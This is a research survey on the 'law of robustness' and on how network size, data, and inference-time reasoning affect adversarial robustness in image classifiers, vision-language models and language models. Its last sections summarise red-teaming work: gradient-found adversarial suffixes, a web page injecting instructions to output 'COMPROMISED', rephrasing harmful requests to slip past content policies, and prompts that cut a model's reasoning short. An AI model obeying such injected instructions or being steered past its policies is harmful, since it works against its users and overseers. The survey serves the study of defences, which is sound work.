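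The theorem needs label noise because a small, smooth network could fit noise-free labels perfectly if they followed a simple rule. Photographs have fairly little label noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. With labels of ±1, random flips at that rate make σ² about 0.13, so ε/σ is at most 0.36. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting σ² more loosely as the difficult part of the problem, which good non-robust models still get wrong, but this interpretation is not part of the proof.

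The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry. This means that, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E[f] is the average of f over the data and c is a constant. In other words, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the chance that f is more than 0.1 away from its average is less than one in two million. With L = 55 the inequality no longer excludes anything. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube satisfy the condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. It is unclear how well photographs fit it.

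Finally, the weights may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and d. Without such a limit, the number of parameters would mean very little, since a single number with enough digits can pick out any function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law by using huge weights and a very contrived activation function.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of ±1. A function f chosen before the training data are drawn has an average at least 1 away from one of the two labels. If that label is +1, then by isoperimetry the chance that f equals +1 at a random input is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n training points have the label +1, so the chance that f fits all of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

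With N such functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large, which is

exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N). A family of networks contains infinitely many functions, but every network in it gives nearly the same outputs as one on a sufficiently fine grid of weight settings. If each of the p weights takes one of m values, the grid has mᵖ points and log N is p·log m, which is how the number of parameters enters the law. Limiting the size of the weights keeps m finite.

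### The scale for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers per image, so nd is about 150 million. The table shows √(nd/p) for several network sizes, first with d = 3,072 and then with an effective dimension of 30.

| Parameters | With d = 3,072 | With d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 1.0 |
| 15 million | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

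A Lipschitz constant of 10 is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem scales the data to a typical length of about 1. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically differ from their average by a quarter of the range, so one unit in the theorem corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 14. If a network outputs ±1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, an attacker needs a perturbation at least 0.1 units long to bring the output to zero. That is an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 1.4, not far below the 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

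The constants also matter a great deal. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For Gaussian data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and a network with 1.5 million parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.01. Any function that fits labels of both signs has a much larger Lipschitz constant anyway. The true threshold may well be far closer to nd, since the constants in such proofs are rarely optimised. But the law is evidence about how the achievable smoothness scales with size, not about how many parameters a particular network needs.

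The table has a second column because photographs do not fill the space of possible pixel values. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and real pictures probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with that lower, effective dimension in place of d, and they prove it for certain curved surfaces. At an effective dimension of 30, a network with 1.5 million parameters would already have reached the threshold.

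They estimated the threshold for two datasets and called the exercise highly speculative. For the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a threshold of roughly one to ten million parameters. In the adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The jump came at fewer parameters than the law suggests, though the estimate is closer than the old rule of one parameter per training example.

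For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 pixel values each, they assumed an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the number of pixel values. This gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a robust model, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to one billion. They raised the "tantalizing possibility" that the only reason there were no robust ImageNet models was that nobody had trained a large enough network. The billion-parameter model that reached 71.0% under AutoAttack is still ten times smaller than the low end of the estimate.

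This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension, and nobody knows which value is appropriate for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the threshold to 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. They add that the size of the surface matters too, because a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions. A 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 would count as 4,000-dimensional, which would bring the threshold back to about 56 billion parameters.

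### Enough parameters do not make a network robust

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a network with more than nd parameters may have a low constant or an extremely high one.

A function with a low Lipschitz constant can fit its training data and still be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can be enough for such a fit. Their function stores every training point and places a smooth bump of height yᵢ around it, which falls to zero at a distance of 1. It fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. But a new random point is almost certainly more than 1 away from all the stored ones, so the function outputs zero there, whatever the correct label is.

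The Lipschitz constant is also the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that look nothing like a photograph. A high value therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist near typical pictures. It can even be an accident of scale, since multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 100 and changes none of the answers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. If a classifier fits noisy labels better than any classifier in its family could fit the true distribution, and p is at least n, this distance is at most of order

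√(p/(nd)).

The distance can exceed order 1/√d only with many more parameters than training examples, and a constant distance again takes about nd parameters. The result assumes isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, and it covers classifiers whose internal functions have jumps, such as networks with rounded activations. This is probably the form of the law most relevant to adversarial examples, but it too only limits how robust a small network can be.

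Training may not find a robust solution even when one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained on points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. A network with one hidden unit per training point can classify them all so robustly that an attacker needs a perturbation proportional to √d, which is about the best possible. Such a network has roughly nd parameters, as many as the law requires.

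Ordinary training does not find it. Vardi and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that if gradient flow brings the training loss to zero and neither class is too rare, the resulting network has a perturbation of length about √(d/n) that flips the label of every training point. This holds for any number of hidden units. If there are about as many training points as dimensions, and the points are almost exactly at right angles to each other, the perturbation's length stays constant while √d grows.

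The perturbation subtracts a little of every positive training example and adds a little of every negative one, or the reverse. It works because training makes each unit's weights a weighted sum of training examples, so the small effects add up over the whole training set. This resembles the linear account of adversarial examples, in which small effects add up over pixels.

The theorem requires fewer training points than dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training pictures as there are pixel values in each picture. In experiments with larger training sets, the same kind of perturbation still flipped almost all the labels, and the size of perturbation needed did not change with the width of the network. Neither the proof nor these experiments involved adversarial training, so they are evidence against the idea that making a network large is enough by itself, but not against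 Christiano's guess about large networks with adversarial training.

In *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, Montanari and Wu (2023) proved that fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights are fragile. For an input of length √d, a single step along the gradient almost certainly flips the sign of the output when d and the width are large. The step can be a vanishing fraction of the input's length. Earlier proofs required the width to stay below a limit, such as an exponential function of d, which left open whether wider networks were safer. Montanari and Wu removed the limit. Their two-layer result also covers nearly every activation function in use, including saturating ones such as the sigmoid. Neither extra width nor a change to one of these activation functions therefore makes a random network robust, though training could change this.

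Robustness can also depend on a network's design. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. "Random features" models, which train only the last layer, were not robust at any size. Models that linearise a network around its starting weights, with an activation function symmetric around zero, became robust once p reached about nd, the minimum the law requires.

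Fitting the training data exactly can also be harmful in itself. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more parameters than examples and no label noise. The correct answer for an input x is θ*·x, where θ* is an unknown vector. The attacker may only change x in directions perpendicular to θ*, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, so they can exploit only the part of the learned weights that is also perpendicular to θ*.

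Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, keeps the model from fitting the data exactly. It shrinks the exploitable part of the weights faster than it damages the useful part. With noise-free data, the penalty does not improve ordinary accuracy, but it does improve accuracy under a sufficiently strong attack. The best penalty was larger for models with more parameters per example. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar benefit in adversarially trained logistic regression with eight parameters per example, where stopping training early also helped. Extra parameters therefore seem to make regularisation more important for robustness.

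### Weaker assumptions and weaker bounds

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and proved a bound for any distribution of inputs with bounded length:

Lip(f) ≥ order of ε√(n/p).

This bound has no factor of d, so order n parameters may be enough for some kinds of data. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1.5 million parameters, √(n/p) is only 0.18. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which still requires order nd parameters for isoperimetric data, because a bound that has to hold for every distribution is weaker. Wu and colleagues present their bound as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with limited weights, but the conjecture counts hidden units and their bound counts parameters. For two-layer networks, their bound is therefore smaller than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

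They also proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size. Fitting more points in the same space leaves less room between them, so the function has to change more quickly. In 3,072 dimensions this bound hardly matters, since 50,000^(1/3072) is 1.004, and even in 30 dimensions it is only 1.4. They conclude that removing training data might improve robustness when the dataset is large relative to the dimension. The success of the CIFAR-10 leader, which trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, suggests that this is poor advice for image classifiers.

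Peter examined data between these extremes, where large deviations are rare but not as rare as under isoperimetry. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most 61n, which for CIFAR-10's sample size means at most about 800,000 parameters. For larger networks the bound weakens to order n√d/p, so it would permit a Lipschitz constant of order 1 with about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10 instead of 150 million. Peter proves that some data do behave this way, but only for much larger networks, where the limit corresponding to 61n is 2²⁸n. The network size needed for a smooth fit may therefore depend heavily on how often unusual pictures occur.

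None of these results concerns accuracy on new pictures under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. Let R be the training error without an attack and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The robust test error then exceeds the robust training error by at least

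σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

If σ² is 0.1, R is zero and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. So a smooth model that has memorised noisy labels will look more robust on its training images than on new ones, however many parameters it has.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Their general bound is of order n^(1/d), like that of Wu and colleagues. For models with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the budget and, with enough data, levels off at a value proportional to 1/ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which enters only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry, so this work does not yet connect model size with robust accuracy.

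### What the law lends to the claim about size

The LessWrong reply attributed adversarial examples to networks being far smaller than brains. The law supports the narrower claim that, if the data are close enough to isoperimetric, a network with far fewer than nd parameters and moderate weights cannot both memorise the label noise and be smooth.

The law also applies to the brain-like remedies. The version for deep networks covers any activation function with a slope of at most 1, including ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, so replacing one with another does not lower the threshold. A weight shared by several connections counts only once, so unrolling a recurrent network makes it deeper without adding parameters. For a network of depth D the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), so ten steps could lower it by a factor of about three. The reduction nearly disappears if the layers do not amplify their inputs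 too much, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that benefits from depth in this way. Training a large network and then deleting most of its weights does not avoid the law either, because the bound depends mainly on the weights that remain.

However, the law does not apply to a network that avoids memorising the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as one way to avoid it, and a very large training set probably has a similar effect. With 300 million pictures, nd is about 920 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any image classifier in this comparison. If the law were the main limit on robustness, the extra data should have made the CIFAR-10 leader worse. More likely, the network never fits its training labels closely enough for the law to apply.

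Theory gives even less support to the comparison with the brain, because whether a network counts as small depends on the number of training examples and the effective dimension of the data, and nobody knows either figure for human vision.

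## What larger networks gain in practice

The law of robustness limits how smooth a small network can be, but it does not predict how much accuracy under attack a larger network gains. Experiments can measure this gain, but researchers use the word "scale" for several different changes: widening a network's layers, adding layers, training on more images, or letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Only the first two add parameters. The effect of each change depends heavily on whether the network had adversarial training.

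### Width

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started with a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with two filters in its first layer, and repeatedly doubled its width. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every picture. Wider networks learned the task, and their loss on adversarial examples kept falling as the width increased. Madry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs larger networks because it requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

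With ordinary training, extra width also improved accuracy under one-step attacks, mostly at small perturbation budgets, but such attacks are weak. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), which also measured capacity by the number of filters, reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but remained vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack. It concludes that capacity brings no real robustness.

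Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found a cost of width even with adversarial training. They considered training losses of the form

loss on the clean picture + λ · (largest rise in loss within the budget),

where λ sets how strongly training punishes sensitivity. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within the budget. They called the share of pictures whose answer never changes, right or wrong, the perturbation stability.

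The 34-layer Wide ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which measures the change in the network's predictions instead of the rise in loss. With λ fixed, clean accuracy rose with width but stability fell steadily. A network five times the basic width had slightly higher robust accuracy than one ten times the basic width.

Their explanation uses the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss within the budget. The loss can rise by at most this constant times the budget, and their analysis of very wide networks suggests that the constant grows with width if λ stays the same. They therefore recommend raising λ for wider networks. Many researchers had instead tuned λ on small networks and reused the same value on large ones. This does not contradict the law of robustness, which does not guarantee that large networks are robust.

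Robustness also depends on which layers hold the parameters. A Wide ResNet has three stages, each with twice as many channels as the one before, so if the stages are equally deep, the last one holds roughly three-quarters of the parameters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reduced the depth or width of each stage in turn and found that only a smaller last stage effectively eased the trade-off between capacity and a low Lipschitz constant. With adversarial training, this smaller network was more robust than the original under both white-box and transfer attacks.

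### Depth

Gowal and colleagues compared a 46-layer Wide ResNet with a wider 28-layer one that had about the same number of parameters. Each took about five hours to train adversarially. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher when both were trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with extra images.

The gains from size were small once networks had hundreds of millions of parameters. Without extra training images, the best 70-layer network tested had 267 million parameters and scored 57.20% under AutoAttack. That was about a third of a percentage point higher than the 56.86% scored by a 34-layer network with 186 million parameters, although the larger network had 44% more parameters.

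Weaker attacks can also make a large network look more robust than it is. One network with 267 million parameters, trained with a variant of adversarial training called MART, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking.

### A formula for size and data

More training images help only if they are good enough. Gowal and colleagues added images from a large web collection to CIFAR-10, starting with those a separate classifier recognised most confidently. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The last half-million images were probably less relevant to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

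Image generators can supply far more pictures than that. Bartoldson and colleagues used them to measure how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. They carried out 238 adversarial training runs. To fit their formulas, they used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match.

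Their main formula for the test loss is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The last term remains however large N and D become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Quality enters through

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

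The loss, L, combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. Their record model has 94 layers and 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, with an average FID of about 1.75. The table applies the formula to this model and to three hypothetical improvements.

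| Network and data | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|
| The record model | 73.5% |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 77.9% |
| Unlimited parameters and pictures, same quality | 83.5% |
| Unlimited parameters and pictures, perfect quality | 89.8% |

The first figure is close to the measured 73.71% under AutoAttack. The others are rough because they lie far outside the range of the experiments. A second formula, which treats data quality differently, puts the permanent part of the loss for perfect data at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. Still, if the fit is roughly right, more parameters alone would add only four or five points to the best CIFAR-10 model, and better data would add more.

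The formula also showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. It scored 70.69%. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%. With high-quality data, they recommend increasing the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

The model still held the record two years later, which fits the forecast of slow growth. The plateau remains untested because approaching it would take vastly more computation. For ImageNet, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The billion-parameter model that reached 71% at 4/255 improved on earlier work by more than ten points, but its developers enlarged both the network and the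 training set and used adversarial training throughout.

### What another point costs

Each adversarial training step in these experiments takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary step. A whole run takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record model. According to the formula, ten times as much computation, divided evenly between a larger network and more pictures of the same quality, would add about 2.4 points. The next tenfold increase would add about 1.8.

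Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Performing them would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures.

Making networks deeper rather than wider has improved robustness for the same training time, up to a point, and shrinking the last stage has improved it while removing parameters. The oscillator networks of Habibi and colleagues took so little computation to train that their reported scores would be a much larger improvement for the computation used, but those scores are too high by an unknown amount.

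### Pictures that people also misread

A plateau below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their record model. In many of them, the perturbation had changed what the picture appeared to show. One horse, for example, now looked like another animal.

Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified all 2,629 attacked pictures without a time limit. The people were right on about 64% of them and GPT-4 on 44%. If people were also right on the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

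The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most participants gave the same wrong answer. Most of the others were too unclear to recognise. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

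This makes 100% accuracy a poor target at a budget of 8/255. A classifier could give the original label for all 727 pictures only by calling a picture a horse when people see a dog. The assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change what a picture shows therefore does not always hold, even at the standard budget for CIFAR-10.

The exact ceiling is much less certain. The three people belonged to the research team, and nobody designed the perturbations to fool them, so 90.46% is not their accuracy under a worst-case attack. The attack also didn't cause all of their mistakes. Their accuracy on the unperturbed versions was about 25% higher, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of those too. AutoAttack would also produce different perturbations for different networks, so the set of invalid pictures is not fixed. Even with these pictures removed, the network is 17 points behind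 people.

### Very large models without adversarial training

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are often far larger than the CIFAR-10 classifiers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, which has billions of parameters. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0 out of 100 on four captioning and question-answering tests. A version called FARE, whose vision component had a light form of adversarial training, averaged 20.1. The third version, Delta2, had adversarial training both while learning to match pictures with text and while learning to follow instructions, and it averaged 61.5.

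They also tested these models, and two more with 72 and 90 billion parameters, on 200 pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. Other researchers had computed the perturbations on different models, so this was a transfer attack. The last column shows the results when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
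|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so their scores are not directly comparable. But both large models lost more than half of their accuracy under an attack that used no information about them. A white-box attack would probably have lowered their accuracy much further.

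Size is no more dependable a defence in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their strongest attack used gradients to find ten tokens (short pieces of text) that changed the model's answer when added to the end of the input. This differs from making a small change to every pixel, but it also tests whether larger models are more robust.

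With ordinary training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. When they identified spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. When they compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

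Adversarial training helped at every size, and on several tasks five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness with fewer examples but more computation. Those that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it. Larger models also coped better when the attacker inserted the tokens slightly before the end of the text, but no model coped reliably when the tokens came at the beginning.

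Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's compute with the defender's. At any fixed model size, doubling both helped the attacker. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so very large models with adversarial training might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That prediction extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how the success of attacks on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters grows with the attacker's computation. It found that the benefit of size differed between types of attack.

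### More computation at inference

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it generate more of them without adding parameters. This is loosely a form of recurrence, because each new word depends on the words already generated. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust without adversarial training against the attacks used.

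The success rate of many attacks on text fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one test, a web page contained the answer to a question along with instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead, and more reasoning made the models ignore those instructions in most settings. Human attackers needed 11.0 attempts on average to make o1-preview break a content policy at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

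More reasoning did not help against every attack.

- When a request for harmful information was ambiguous, attackers could rephrase it until answering no longer clearly broke the rules, and extra reasoning made little difference.
- An attacker with access to the model's internals could replace words with arbitrary vectors. With enough unrestricted vectors, the attack succeeded almost every time.
- Some prompts persuaded the model to reason less, which made other attacks more effective, especially on o1-mini.
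- In some cases the model got stuck in unproductive reasoning. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones.

Perturbed pictures also fooled a version of o1 that can process images. On the same 200 pictures that McDonald and colleagues used, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

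McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the attacked input fairly well. Reasoning raised the accuracy of FARE and Delta2 on attacked pictures by about ten points. The ordinary models gained between 0.5 and 6.5 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant at the researchers' chosen 1% level. InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, gained much from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after its vision component had been adversarially trained.

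They found a similar pattern with a white-box attack at the very large budget of 64/255. Here they repeated a sentence in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's answer, instead of using reasoning. With five repetitions, the average number of PGD steps needed to fool Delta2 rose from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. The number of steps measures how hard the attacker has to work, not how often the attack fails, and both models were usually fooled in the end.

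Robustness also depends on who can read the model's reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve openly available reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one 32-billion-parameter model ignored about 75% of inserted instructions, up from about 35%. Robustness to harmful requests barely changed.

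Longer reasoning made every type of attack more successful when success was judged by the reasoning instead of the final answer. One model's robustness to inserted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each additional token is another chance for the model to reveal a secret or begin following the attacker. If the chance were one in 10,000 per token, it would add up to about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This need not cause harm if nobody else sees the reasoning, but a model that can use external tools while reasoning may act on it before giving an answer.

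Adversarial training and longer reasoning also add computation at different stages. Adversarial training adds it once, before the network is used, and the finished network classifies a picture with a single forward pass. Longer reasoning requires no new training but adds computation to every answer, and going from 100 to 16,000 tokens means generating up to 160 times as much text. The evidence so far suggests that defending against attacks on pictures would require both.
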